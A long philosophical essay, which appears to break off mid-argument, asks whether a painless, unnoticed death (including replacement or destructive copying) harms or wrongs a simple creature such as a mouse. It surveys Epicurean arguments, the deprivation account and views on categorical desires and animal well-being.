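# Can destruction that a creature cannot perceive harm or wrong it?

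## What does it mean to destroy a creature that cannot notice it?

The ethics of killing is the branch of moral philosophy that tries to explain when and why it is wrong to end a life. The usual explanations are that the victim suffers, dreads death, or has plans that death cuts short. A creature with a simple mind that dies instantly and without pain may do none of these things, and philosophers disagree about whether its death is bad for it and whether killing it wrongs it. They have mostly discussed farm animals, pets and newborn infants. In a related debate, about what makes someone the same individual over time, philosophers also consider an imaginary machine that destroys a body and builds an exact copy of it.

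One example can carry most of the argument. A healthy mouse is asleep in a cage. It has 500 days ahead of it, each worth one unit of welfare to the mouse, where welfare means how well its life goes for it. (Nobody can measure a mouse's welfare in units. The numbers only keep the comparisons straight.) A device destroys the mouse before it can wake. No other animal depends on it and no human being will miss it. What happens next varies:

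- Case A: nothing takes its place.
- Case B: the owner of the device creates a different mouse, which would not otherwise have existed and which also has 500 days ahead, each worth one unit.
- Case C: the device records the structure of the mouse in the act of destroying it and builds an exact copy from the record. The copy wakes in the same cage and lives out the 500 days. The name for this procedure here is destructive copying.

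### Harm, wrongs and a worse world

Asking whether any of this is bad combines at least four separate questions: whether the destruction harmed the mouse, how much, whether it wronged the mouse, and whether it left the world worse.

From here on, to harm an individual means to leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been. *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals* (Cholbi 2017) applies this comparison to death by setting the life an animal actually has against the life it would have had if it had died later. Death harmed the animal if the longer life would have been better, and benefited it if the longer life would have been worse. This method avoids comparing being alive with being dead, which is arguably impossible. The mouse's welfare before tonight is the same in both lives and cancels out, so in case A the difference is 500 units. It is also 500 in case B, because the newcomer's welfare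 doesn't count towards the mouse's. In case C the difference is zero if the animal that wakes up is the mouse that went to sleep, and 500 if it is a different animal.

Cholbi mentions another definition, by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which harm is a clash between a person's will and the situation the person ends up in. He doubts that even clever animals have the self-conception that such a clash requires, so he keeps the comparative definition for them. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, use the word "harm" more narrowly. They follow the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan in distinguishing "harms", which cause bad experiences, from "deprivations", which remove the chance of good ones. Both leave an animal worse off than it might have been, so both count as harm in the comparative sense. Whether a creature can be worse off through a loss it never experiences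 is a separate dispute.

People who agree that there is some harm can also disagree about its size. They may grant that the mouse had 500 good days coming but deny that losing them matters to a mouse as much as one might expect from that number. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, holds that a creature with no conception of its own future can have only a very weak interest in continuing to live.

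If one simply adds up welfare, the world's total falls by 500 units in case A and does not change in cases B and C. An impersonal reason, meaning a reason to make the world contain more good regardless of whose good it is, therefore counts against the destruction in case A but gives no grounds for preferring the original or the newcomer in case B. These totals do not measure the mouse's own loss. Browning and Veit point out that in farming, breeding another animal may show that a killing is no worse all things considered, but not that it is no worse for the animal killed.

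To wrong an individual is to fail in a duty to that individual in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* connects wronging with moral status. A being has moral status, or is a "moral patient", if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. On non-utilitarian views, anyone who acts without justification against the reasons created by a being's moral status does wrong and also wrongs that being. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, can speak of wronging a being but do not need to.

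Harming someone and wronging them are different, and either can happen without the other. A doctor who gives a sleeping patient an injection she has refused wrongs her even if it does her good. A runner who wins the prize leaves the runner-up worse off but wrongs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very strong reason not to interfere with beings of the highest moral status, which holds whether or not the interference harms them. If a mouse had that kind of claim against interference, the destruction in case C could wrong it even if the copying left it no worse off. Few philosophers would give a mouse such high status, and whether it has any claim at all is an open question.

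An act can also be wrong without wronging its apparent victim. On one reading, Kant objected to cruelty to animals because it might make people more likely to be cruel to each other. On this view, cruelty is wrong but does not wrong the animal. The mouse's inability to complain, however, does not show whether it can be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* distinguishes beings that can recognise a moral claim from beings that can be wronged. The second group is larger and includes newborn babies, who cannot yet recognise moral claims.

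### Three ways of not noticing

The mouse does not notice its own destruction for three reasons. It is asleep, and the device works too fast for any creature to feel it, even one that is awake. The mouse also presumably cannot form the thought that it will cease to exist or that something else will take its place.

Each of these can occur without the others. A woman who dies of carbon monoxide poisoning in the night is unaware only because she is asleep. If she had been awake, she might have felt ill, understood what was happening and been terrified. A man standing next to a large explosion is awake and knows what death is, but the blast kills him before his nerves can transmit any sensation of it. A mouse in a cat's jaws feels a great deal but presumably has no thought of its own non-existence.

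Laboratories already destroy animals roughly as fast as the imaginary device would. Some researchers kill rodents with a burst of microwaves aimed at the head, because chemical activity in the brain continues after death and would otherwise spoil their measurements. *Protocol for high-power, brain-focused microwave fixation to define rodent metabolism* reports that the animals lose consciousness in under 100 milliseconds and die in under one second. These upper bounds are not zero, so perfectly unfelt destruction remains an idealisation, but one fairly close to existing practice.

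An argument that relies on one of these three kinds of unawareness may fail for another. If nothing can harm a creature without affecting its experience, then the speed of the device is what matters, and the same verdict should apply to the man beside the explosion. If death harms only those who want to go on living, then what matters is what the mouse can think and want, not whether it was asleep. Hardly anyone believes that a murderer does less harm by waiting until the victim is asleep.

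### What the mouse would have to be able to think

How far the mouse is from having the missing thought depends on its self-representation, which covers any way in which a creature registers itself. The simplest form is bodily awareness. A mouse that pulls its foot off a hot surface registers where its foot is and that something is wrong with it, and it can do so without thinking about itself. Philosophers call this kind of awareness pre-reflective. Self-recognition is more demanding, because the creature has to identify something, such as a reflection in a mirror, as itself. Thinking of oneself as lasting through time, with a past one can remember and a future one can imagine, is more demanding still. Browning and Veit call this capacity "mental time travel".

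Even a creature that can think about its own future may not grasp that it will die. Cholbi suggests that any self-consciousness animals have is episodic, meaning that they are aware of themselves at particular moments but not of having a life that runs through childhood and adulthood to an end. They probably have no idea that their lives are finite. A dog might look forward to its evening meal without knowing that it will one day die.

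Replacement is even harder to understand. To fear it, a creature would have to understand that something could be exactly like it in every respect and still be something else. Many adult humans struggle with that idea, and it would be odd if destroying a mouse could harm or wrong it only if the mouse understood it.

Writers use "self-conscious" for different points on this scale, which causes some confusion. In McMahan's discussion, a wholly non-self-conscious individual has no conception of itself as having a life ahead of it. A mouse with keen bodily awareness could still be non-self-conscious in that sense. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is also distinct from every grade of self-representation. The mouse could enjoy warmth, food and company through all of its 500 days without ever thinking about itself. Where real mice fall on the scale is an empirical question.

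### The same mouse, or one just like it

Case C depends on an ambiguity in the word "same". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) defines two things as qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other, and as numerically identical when they are one thing and not two. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, illustrates the difference with two white billiard balls. They may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If he paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball.

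A living thing, like the painted ball, can change and remain the same thing. A mouse at the end of its 500 days is slower and greyer than it was at the start, but it is the same mouse. The replacement in case B is plainly a different animal. When the copy in case C wakes, it is far more like the mouse that fell asleep than the original would have been a month later. But exact likeness is not enough to establish that the copy is the same mouse, since two billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls.

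The copy could not tell us whether it was the original mouse, even if it could talk. It would head for the same food dish and avoid the same smells, and it would remember no interruption. Parfit observes that a person who came out of such a process would be inclined to believe he was the original, but that this belief could not show that he was, since a mere replica would have it too. Intelligence therefore would not help a creature notice the destruction in case C. If a philosopher were destructively copied in her sleep, the person who woke up would notice nothing wrong either.

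### Where the question comes up

Slaughter is by far the largest practical setting. Browning and Veit put the number of land animals killed for food at over 65 billion a year. They quote the RSPCA, the British animal-welfare charity, which regards slaughter as humane if the animal dies at once, or is insensible until it dies, without pain or distress. The destruction of the mouse would easily meet that standard. Browning and Veit propose a stricter one, under which humane killing must do little or no harm of any kind, including the loss of future pleasures. Ordinary farming also resembles case B, because farms breed new animals to replace those they kill, but the animals often have bad lives and their deaths are often neither instant nor painless. In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, the philosopher Harman (2011) finds it puzzling that people commonly accept a strong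 reason against cruelty to animals but see no comparably strong reason against killing them painlessly.

Owners who euthanize a pet usually mean it as a kindness, and the difficulty is choosing when to do it. Cholbi imagines Ridge, a twelve-year-old dog with cancer. In Cholbi's view, the right time to end Ridge's life is when living longer would neither benefit nor harm him. Killing Ridge before then would wrong him, and waiting too long would show him too little respect, even though Ridge cannot have a view on the matter.

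The subject becomes much more uncomfortable with newborn infants, who also lack any conception of their own future. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1979 that painlessly killing an animal without self-consciousness could be permissible if one brought another into existence whose life would contain at least as much good. He later accepted that the same must hold for human beings at a similar mental level. McMahan recalls that this extension, not the original claim about animals, made Singer a target of public abuse. Most people believe that infants have the highest moral status and that most animals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no existing theory fully justifies both parts of that belief.

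Case C occurs in its pure form only with copying machines, which belong to science fiction. Parfit's Teletransporter scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and sends the information to Mars, where a second machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. Some people regard the machine as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think using it would be a terrible mistake.

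## Can a creature be harmed by something it never experiences?

In case A, the device destroys the mouse without it feeling anything, and nothing takes its place. Someone who thinks this is bad for the mouse will probably say that it missed 500 good days. The oldest reply is that the mouse no longer exists, so it cannot be deprived of them.

### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, tries to convince his reader that "death is nothing to us". He gives two reasons. Everything good or bad involves awareness, and death is the loss of all awareness. Also, nobody ever meets death: while we exist it has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, points out that the remark about never meeting death supports two different arguments, one about the victim's existence and one about time. That makes three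 arguments in all. Reworded to cover animals as well as people, their premises are:

1. Nothing is bad for a creature unless the creature feels it as bad.
2. A dead creature feels nothing.
3. Nothing is bad for a creature unless the creature exists when it happens.
4. A dead creature does not exist.
5. Whatever is bad for a creature is bad for it at some time.
6. There is no time at which death is bad for the creature that dies.

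Premises 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 each form a pair that implies death is not bad for the one who dies, so a critic has to find a false premise in each pair. Almost everyone in the debate assumes that death is the permanent end of the individual, which makes premises 2 and 4 true. Critics therefore attack premises 1 and 3, and either 5 or 6.

Epicurus's argument applies to victims with complex minds as well as simple ones. As Fuller (2022) remarks in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, if Epicurus is right, then death cannot be bad for animals because it cannot be bad for anyone. People who think that a man suffers a misfortune when someone shoots him in his sleep have rejected Epicurus, so they cannot consistently use his argument when the victim is a mouse. They would need another reason to treat the mouse differently, such as the claim that only creatures with plans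 can lose a future.

Epicurus mainly wanted to cure people of fear. He thought it foolish to dread something that will not hurt when it comes. The mouse already has the composure he recommends. His letter also gives a reason to doubt that extra days are worth much. By pleasure he means freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble, and he thinks a creature free of both needs nothing more. On that view, a comfortable mouse might gain nothing from 500 more comfortable days. The mouse example depends on his being wrong about this, since it counts each day as worth one unit.

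### Must a harm be felt?

Premise 1 is a strong form of the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can harm an individual unless it affects its experience. "Affects" is ambiguous, and McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) distinguishes two meanings. On the Narrow Experience Requirement, an event can be bad for someone only if he experiences it as bad. On the Wide Experience Requirement, it can be bad for him only if it makes some difference to his conscious experience. A painless death fails the narrow test because the victim never feels it, but passes the wide test because he would otherwise have gone on having experiences. McMahan observes that people often confuse the two requirements and so assume they must reject both to believe that death is bad.

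Suppose a dog's owner plans to give it leftover roast chicken at six o'clock, but at five a guest who dislikes dogs throws the chicken away. The dog eats its usual biscuits, which it likes well enough. It knows nothing about the chicken and feels nothing unpleasant. The narrow requirement implies that the guest did not harm the dog. The wide requirement allows that he did, because the dog would have enjoyed the chicken more than the biscuits.

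The dog seems to have lost something small. The narrow requirement seems much less plausible when the losses are larger. An owner who was tired of walking the dog could put a sedative in its water every morning, so that it slept dreamlessly through half its life. If the drug had no unpleasant effects, the narrow requirement implies that this would not harm the dog. That is hard to believe, and if it is false, so is premise 1. An Epicurean could adopt the wide requirement instead, but that does not imply that a painless death is harmless.

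### Betrayed friends and contented infants

Philosophers usually attack premise 1 with examples about people. In *Death* (1970), Nagel describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. He never suffers from it, so premise 1 implies that none of this is a misfortune for him. Nagel suggests that betrayal is bad in itself, which would also explain why people suffer when they discover it.

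An Epicurean might object that the man could have found out, whereas nobody can find out that he is dead. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, whom Cyr quotes, changed the example to meet this objection. In his version, the friends arrange for a man called White to do whatever it takes to stop the news from reaching the victim if one of them decides to confess. The victim now cannot find out, and the betrayal still seems bad for him.

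In another of Nagel's examples, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he has no worries. He does not mind his condition, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. We see the misfortune only when we consider the person he was and the person he could have been now. Nagel concludes that what is good or bad for someone depends on his history and possibilities as well as his state at a given moment.

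These examples rely on things that people care about and dogs presumably do not. Suppose the guest who threw away the chicken also makes cruel jokes about the dog on the phone. The dog's evening goes just as it would have otherwise, and it is difficult to name anything the dog has lost. The same is true if the owner secretly despises the dog but feeds, walks and strokes it just as a loving owner would. The betrayed man wanted real friends, not people who merely behaved like friends. A dog probably cannot draw that distinction, let alone care about it. Even if the betrayal cases show that premise 1 is false of human beings, it may still be true of dogs and mice.

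The brain injury example applies partly to animals. A sheepdog might be unable to herd after an injury but happy to lie by the stove. If it enjoyed herding much more than it enjoys the stove, it has lost some pleasure. If it enjoys the stove just as much, only someone who values a dog's skills for their own sake will think it worse off. Most people, though, would pity the injured man however happy he was. The sheepdog's clearest loss is of pleasure, and the missed chicken is a simpler example of that. The chicken example shows that premise 1 is false even of a creature with no thoughts about loyalty or achievement.

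### Is the wide requirement true?

Some hedonists, who believe that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, accept the wide requirement. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that something can harm a being only if it changes what her experiences are like. Like Cholbi, he measures harm by comparing whole lives. Epicurus was also a hedonist, but he judged harm by what a person feels when the event happens. Bramble can therefore accept that death can harm the person who dies, which Epicurus denied.

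In *Does the meat industry harm animals?* (Oxford University Press), Bramble applies the comparison to a family dog, Gertie. Gertie spends the day in the park, where she chases sticks, meets new dogs and smells things she has never smelled before. If she had died peacefully in her sleep the night before, she would have missed all this. Bramble thinks this death would have been bad for her even if she had no desires about the future.

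Bramble defends the experience requirement by considering fame after death. He reasons that if fame or success could benefit someone without affecting her experiences, it could benefit her after she died. But Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson led lonely lives, and almost nobody appreciated their work while they were alive. They became enormously famous after they died, and we do not think this made their lives fortunate. Bramble concludes that nothing can benefit or harm the dead, and that the best explanation is that benefits and harms have to affect experience.

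Another possible explanation of the same judgement is that an event can be directly good or bad for someone only if it happens during her lifetime. Van Gogh's later fame would then have done him no good, but a secret betrayal while he was alive could still have harmed him. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is alive if it does not matter whether she experiences anything. This is easy to answer for some goods. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself, for example, can say that this good ends at death because a friendship ends when one of the friends dies. The answer works less well for fame, which can continue after a person's death.

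Another argument for the requirement starts from the common belief that only sentient beings can fare well or badly. If all benefits and harms had to affect experience, that would explain why nothing is good or bad for a rock. But the belief doesn't settle whether the requirement is true, because it would be just as true if welfare consisted in getting what one wants and only conscious beings could want anything. A woman could then be worse off because a wish of hers had failed without her knowledge, while a rock could not be worse off because it has no wishes.

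Neither argument is conclusive, but the verdict on the mouse does not depend on them. The device changes what the mouse will experience by ending its experience, so the destruction satisfies the wide requirement, whether or not that requirement is true. Whether hedonism is the right way to develop the requirement also makes little difference here. Some supporters of the requirement think that novelty, compassion or a sense of self-understanding can give an experience value beyond the pleasure in it. They might value a mouse's day differently, but a day the mouse enjoys would still be worth something to it.

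### What death takes away

The main alternative to Epicurus is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for an individual because of the good life it takes away. As a formula:

**harm of a death = value of the life the victim would have had − value of the life it actually had**

This is Cholbi's comparison of two lives again, and it gives the same loss of 500 units in case A. If the mouse had already accumulated 200 units of welfare, for instance, the loss would be 700 − 200.

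The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a cat would have caught the mouse ten days later, the device deprived it of 10 units, ignoring any suffering the cat would have caused. If the mouse had a painful disease and each of its remaining 500 days would have been worth minus one, the harm is minus 500, which means the device benefited the mouse.

Browning and Veit apply the deprivation account to farm animals. They argue that welfare should cover a whole lifetime and include pleasures as well as suffering. On this view, killing an animal early reduces its welfare even if the killing is painless. They say animal-welfare scientists have not usually treated death as a welfare issue. Two likely reasons are that these scientists assess welfare at a given moment and that they think only what an animal experiences can affect it.

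Browning and Veit also consider an objection based on broiler chickens, some of which grow so fast that their legs become painful, and live crowded in indoor barns with poor air. If such a chicken has only suffering ahead, the formula implies that slaughter benefits it. Browning and Veit answer that the chicken could have had a good life, as animals rescued from farms do in sanctuaries. This answer compares the chicken's short life with one it *could* have had, rather than the one it *would* have had without slaughter. That is a reasonable way to measure what the farm as a whole has done to the chicken, but it does not show that the slaughter made matters worse, because the farmer was never going to send the chicken to a sanctuary.

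Only some of the lives a creature might have had can count as losses. Nagel regards this limit as the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil. People think it tragic that Keats died in his twenties but not that Tolstoy died at 82, and blindness is no misfortune for a mole. Perhaps missing out on a life much longer than is normal for one's species is no misfortune either. Nagel is not convinced, because living longer could be good even though everyone dies. Case A avoids the problem because the mouse is healthy and would have had the 500 days if nobody had switched on the device.

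A more damaging question is whether 500 similar days are better for an animal than a few. Bramble thinks that more life is good for Gertie because it would bring her *qualitatively new* pleasures, and he denies that animals' pleasures are just more of the same. He may be right about a dog in a park, but a laboratory mouse in a bare cage, eating the same pellets every day, is a harder case. If repeated pleasures add nothing to a life, most of the mouse's 500 days might be worth nothing to it. Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue that Bramble should give up the claim that repeated pleasures add nothing. They admit that he would then lose a reply to an old objection to hedonism, that enough crude pleasure could make a life better than one containing slightly less pleasure of a higher kind. Still, the claim does seem too strong. A dog that has enjoyed its dinner a thousand times appears to enjoy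 it the next evening as well, and it would be strange to say that the last few hundred dinners did it no good.

Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, raised another objection to deprivation: nobody minds not having existed before birth, so it seems irrational to mind not existing after death. Nagel replies that death takes away time in which the victim would have been alive, whereas birth does not, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Mice are a partial exception, because laboratories freeze mouse embryos and thaw them later, so a particular mouse might have been born a year sooner. The formula can handle this case, because an earlier birth would normally have made the mouse's life earlier but no longer, so the mouse loses nothing by being born late.

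### Does the victim have to exist?

An Epicurean can accept everything said about the chicken and still point out that the dog was alive at six o'clock, whereas the dead mouse does not exist on any of the days it supposedly loses. This objection relies on premise 3, which McMahan calls the Existence Requirement.

He tests it on a man who is on holiday on a remote island. On Friday the man's life's work collapses at home. The news cannot reach him before Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. Suppose the collapse was a misfortune for him even though he never heard of it. Premise 3 implies that it would not have been a misfortune if it had happened just after he died, and it is hard to believe that the order matters so much. Cyr discusses a similar case from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. If someone had burned the *Aeneid* when Virgil died, the significance of his life's work would have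 been quite different, and this would plausibly have been bad for him.

These cases have the same limitation as the betrayals. A mouse leaves no life's work behind, and anyone persuaded by what Bramble says about Van Gogh will doubt that events after death can harm even an artist. Nagel's remark about comas is more useful here. He says that almost everyone would be indifferent between immediate death and an immediate coma followed by death twenty years later, without waking up.

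Suppose that the device puts the mouse into a dreamless sleep for 500 days instead of destroying it, and that the mouse dies at the end of the sleep. The mouse exists throughout, so premise 3 does not rule out that the sleep harms it. It loses 500 units, as in case A. It would be strange if the sleep deprived the mouse of everything it had ahead of it and the destruction deprived it of nothing, when the only difference is that the sleeping mouse's body stays alive for those 500 days.

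Nussbaum's own statement of the Epicurean argument, which Cyr quotes, requires the victim to exist as a subject of at least *possible* experience. A mouse that cannot wake up is arguably no longer such a subject, so an Epicurean could reply that the sleep does not harm it either. But if there were an antidote beside the cage that nobody ever used, the mouse could wake up, and so on this view the sleep could harm it. Without the antidote, the sleep would not harm the mouse, even though its 500 days would be exactly the same. A defender of premise 3 can accept this result, but it makes the premise much less plausible.

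Another present-day Epicurean reply, *Death does not harm the one who dies*, rejects both of the usual arguments for the deprivation account. The first, defended by the philosophers Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, appeals to what the dead would have enjoyed. The paper objects that this argument presupposes that their principle about harm applies to the dead. The second, made by Nagel and Fischer in different versions, compares death with betrayal. The objection to the first argument has some force, since subtracting the value of one life from that of another does not prove that the shortfall is bad *for* anybody. Nagel's answer is that the loss must belong to someone who existed at a definite time and place, but the loss itself need not have a location. The children Beethoven never had lost nothing because they never existed, but a mouse that is killed did exist, so the loss can belong to it.

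Sušnik defends Epicurus by distinguishing whether death is bad for the person who died from whether it makes that person's life worse. In his example, the gods give Sisyphus a desire to roll his stone up a hill for ever. Sisyphus finds the work gratifying, but one might still think his life is poor. Similarly, death might make a life worse without being bad for the person. This distinction is less helpful with a mouse, whatever its merits for human lives. The mouse's life is good only because of the days the mouse enjoys. If the life is worse for lacking 500 of them, it is hard to see how the mouse is not worse off too.

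McMahan offers a fallback for anyone who still finds premise 3 compelling. Staying alive can be good for the mouse even if dying is not bad for it. It is clear who benefits from another good day, because the mouse is there to enjoy it. Destroying the mouse prevents that good, which could be a reason not to destroy it. McMahan compares this loss with what happens when someone who would have had a good life never comes into existence. The comparison weakens the fallback, since most people think it is worse to destroy a sleeping mouse than not to breed one. McMahan prefers to reject premise 3 outright, because death, unlike never existing, happens to actual individuals and can deprive them of something.

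### When is the mouse worse off?

It is still unclear when the harm would occur. If the device goes off at midnight, the mouse is as well off before midnight as it would have been anyway, and after midnight it no longer exists. Nagel illustrates the problem by noting that Bach had more of the good of life than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not suffered more of the evil of death than Proust, although he has been dead much longer.

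Bradley rejects premise 6. He holds that death is bad for its victim at the later times when the victim would otherwise have been faring well. On each of the 500 days after the destruction, the mouse's welfare is zero when it would have been one. The harm stops on the day the mouse would have died anyway, so it does not accumulate for ever, as Shakespeare's might seem to. This fits how we would date the dog's loss, to six o'clock, when it would have been eating chicken. Critics object that a dead mouse does not have a welfare of zero, because it has no welfare at all. But a mouse in a dreamless sleep has no good or bad experiences either, and it seems natural to give it a zero, so Bradley can ask why a dead mouse should be different.

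Other philosophers also reject premise 6 but date the harm differently. Some place it before death. They think a woman working on a book she will not live to finish is already worse off, because her efforts will come to nothing. This answer fits the sleeping mouse badly, because the mouse has no such efforts under way. Others place the harm at the moment of death, which gives it a definite date, but the mouse has not yet missed any good days at that moment. Feldman holds that the death is bad eternally, since it is always true that the longer life would have been better. This seems to tell us when the comparison is true rather than when the mouse is worse off, which was the question. A newer proposal is to date the harm by the events that make the comparison true.

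The remaining option is to reject premise 5 and deny that every harm must have a date. Nagel leans this way when he says that the misfortune of death cannot easily be located, even though the person who suffers it can. The formula fits this view because it compares two whole lives, not particular days. Similarly, cutting the last twenty minutes from a film makes the film shorter, but there is no minute of the film at which it is shorter.

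## Must a creature be able to care about its future in order to lose it?

Comparing two whole lives gives the mouse a loss of 500 units only if a mouse's life has a value as a whole, and the loss matters only if it is bad for the mouse to have a worse life than it might have had. Several philosophers who think Epicurus was wrong about people think he was right about animals, because they doubt one of these assumptions. They say a mouse that dies had nothing planned, unlike a man who dies in his sleep with things he still wanted to do.

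In *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Bradley sets out an argument that death is sometimes bad for a cow. Its first premise is the deprivation account, which says that a death is bad for its victim if it lowers the victim's lifetime welfare. He adds that death sometimes lowers a cow's lifetime welfare, for instance when the cow would have had several more years of mostly pleasant grazing. The philosophers Ruth Cigman and Christopher Belshaw reject the first premise because they think a death has to do more than lower lifetime welfare to be bad for its victim. David Velleman denies that cows have any lifetime welfare for death to lower.

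In *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death*, Bower and Fischer (2017) note that one way to defend killing animals that have had good lives is to argue that death is not bad for them.

### Reasons to go on living

The argument from desire goes back to Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Suppose a woman wants her boiler to work next winter, but only because she expects to be alive and would rather not be cold. This desire is conditional on her being alive, so it gives her no reason to stay alive. She also wants to see her daughter qualify as a doctor in three years, which does give her a reason to live until then. Williams calls this second kind of desire categorical.

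Death affects conditional and categorical desires differently. Suppose a man wants to have an umbrella tomorrow if it rains. If the day turns out dry, he is no worse off without one. Bradley would say that the dry weather *cancelled* his desire rather than frustrated it. Death cancels conditional desires in the same way. Bradley describes a bedridden woman who is tired of living but still wants someone to bring her painkillers. If she dies before they arrive, it would be odd to say that she missed out on them. A creature whose desires were all like hers could die without any of them being frustrated. Williams concluded that death is bad only for someone with at least one categorical desire.

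Cigman applied this idea to animals in 1981. In a passage that Bradley quotes, she says that anyone who has a categorical desire must understand that death closes off a possible future for ever, or must have grasped that idea and rejected it in favour of immortality. A mouse has done neither, so on her view death is no misfortune for it. She still says we have an obligation not to make animals suffer gratuitously.

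Belshaw also thinks that death is bad only for those with categorical desires, and he doubts that animals have any. Petrică Nițoaia objects that animals have a strong survival instinct, so living can be in their interests even without an express desire to live. In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, Belshaw answers that trees have a survival instinct too. They search for water with their roots, fight disease and grow protective tissue over wounds. We might say that an early death is bad for a tree without thinking it bad that the tree dies. Browning and Veit report that he makes a similar comparison with a tractor, for which a lack of oil is bad. Belshaw can therefore admit that death harms the mouse in the comparative sense and still deny that this harm matters morally.

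Comparing animals with trees is a fair answer to an argument from instinct, because a tree's efforts to survive are not evidence of what it wants. The comparison is much less convincing as an account of what a mouse has to lose. Browning and Veit reply that nothing feels good or bad to a tree or a tractor, whereas an animal's experiences matter to the animal, even if it could not have desired them in advance.

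### How hard is it to have a categorical desire?

Bradley thinks that if cows have desires at all, they can have categorical ones. He imagines a cow that is killed by a cannonball while walking towards some grass it wants. The cow simply wanted the grass, and it would be strange to say that it wanted the grass on condition that it would be alive to eat it. Conditional desires are more complicated, so anyone sceptical about the minds of cows should doubt that they have conditional desires before doubting that they have categorical ones.

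Belshaw would presumably reply that he doesn't mean desires like wanting grass. He contrasts wanting a mate right now with wanting to settle down and raise a family. But this makes it unclear how demanding a categorical desire is supposed to be. If it is merely a desire that doesn't depend on the assumption that one will be alive, a hungry mouse can have one, and death can frustrate it. If it has to be something a creature could consider and treat as a reason to go on living, neither a mouse nor a baby can have one. David DeGrazia, whom Bradley cites, raised this problem for Cigman's view in 1996, arguing that if death is bad only for those who understand it, it is not at all bad for infants or toddlers.

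Cigman's requirement has another odd consequence if there is an afterlife. A man who believes that death is the end would then misunderstand death completely, but he would still meet the requirement, so his death could be bad for him. Bradley asks why a false belief about death should help make death bad for the person who holds it.

The cow with the cannonball does not settle case A, because the sleeping mouse may not want anything in particular. Bradley has a separate argument that covers it. Suppose the woman who is tired of living would have started to want things again within a few days, and would have got them. If she dies before then, she loses something good, even though she did not yet want it. Belshaw says of a similar case that he is "not sure" death is bad for such a person. He needs to say that it isn't, because the sleeping mouse is in much the same position. If it lives, it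 will want its breakfast tomorrow and will get it. If satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, it is hard to see why only the desires a creature has when it dies should count.

Bradley also doubts that the painkiller example supports Williams's argument. The woman wants painkillers only to be free of pain, and death would also free her from pain. But a cow presumably wants to eat grass for its own sake, and death would not satisfy that desire.

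Harman attacks the argument from desire with two further examples. One is a woman so depressed that she has no desires or plans for the future, but whose family is about to get her treatment that will work. The other is a woman who lives in the moment and enjoys life without expecting or planning anything. Harman thinks death would be bad for both of them. The depressed woman is not much like a mouse, since she presumably had plans before she fell ill, and we may be thinking of those plans when we pity her. The woman who lives in the moment is more like a mouse, but she is so unlike anyone we know that it is hard to be confident about her.

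### Good moments that never add up

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, reaches the same verdict about animals without requiring the victim to have any particular desire. He starts with people, comparing two lives that contain equal amounts of well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and ends in a peaceful retirement, while the other begins blissfully and ends in misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life better. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage seem to do less damage to a life if the couple eventually become happy together than if they divorce and find happiness with other people, even if every later day is equally pleasant. Velleman concludes that the value of a human life depends on how its events are related and is not the sum of its moments.

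He explains this by saying that what is good for a creature depends on its point of view. People have two points of view. They live in the present moment, and they can also think about their lives as a whole, so they can fare well or badly in both respects. He believes that a cow has only the present moment. His argument that death cannot harm it has six steps:

1. A cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time.
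2. So it cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it has.
3. Nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it.
4. So no sequence of moments is better for a cow than another, and a longer life is no better for it than a shorter one.
5. There is no moment at which death makes a cow badly off, because a dead cow does not exist.
6. So death does not harm a cow.

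Step 3 requires only a capacity to care. Harman's depressed woman is therefore not a counterexample to Velleman, because she could care about her future even though she currently does not. A mouse lacks that capacity, and no treatment would give it one without turning it into a different kind of creature. Infants are a harder case because they cannot care about their futures yet but will if they grow up, and it is unclear whether that is enough for what Velleman calls "the bare capacity".

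Step 5 applies Epicurus's argument about time only to animals. Velleman agrees with Nagel that a person's death can be bad without being bad at any particular time, because it can spoil the story of a life that the person cares about. A cow has no such story, so he thinks anything bad for it must be bad at some particular time.

An obvious objection is that each good day is good for the cow, so a hundred must be better for it than one, whether or not it can count. Velleman replies that this treats well-being as a kind of stuff that piles up, when the value of two things together often differs from the sum of their separate values. A second egg roll, for example, is usually worth less than the first. To add up a cow's good days, we have to assume how much each day contributes when the cow has already had others. Simple addition assumes that every day contributes the same amount, but nothing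 in the cow's point of view supports that assumption over any other. Velleman therefore thinks that any method of combining its days is arbitrary, and that its good and bad moments do not add up to anything, not even zero. On this view, each of the mouse's 500 days would be good for it when it came, but the figure of 500 units would not measure anything the mouse could lose.

### The tortured cow

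Bradley replies by comparing two possible futures for a cow, one in which somebody tortures it constantly until it dies and one in which it is happy and free. Velleman can say that the happy future contains better moments, but not that it is better for the cow, because he denies that one sequence of moments can be better for a cow than another. Bradley says that this cannot be right, and it is very hard to disagree with him.

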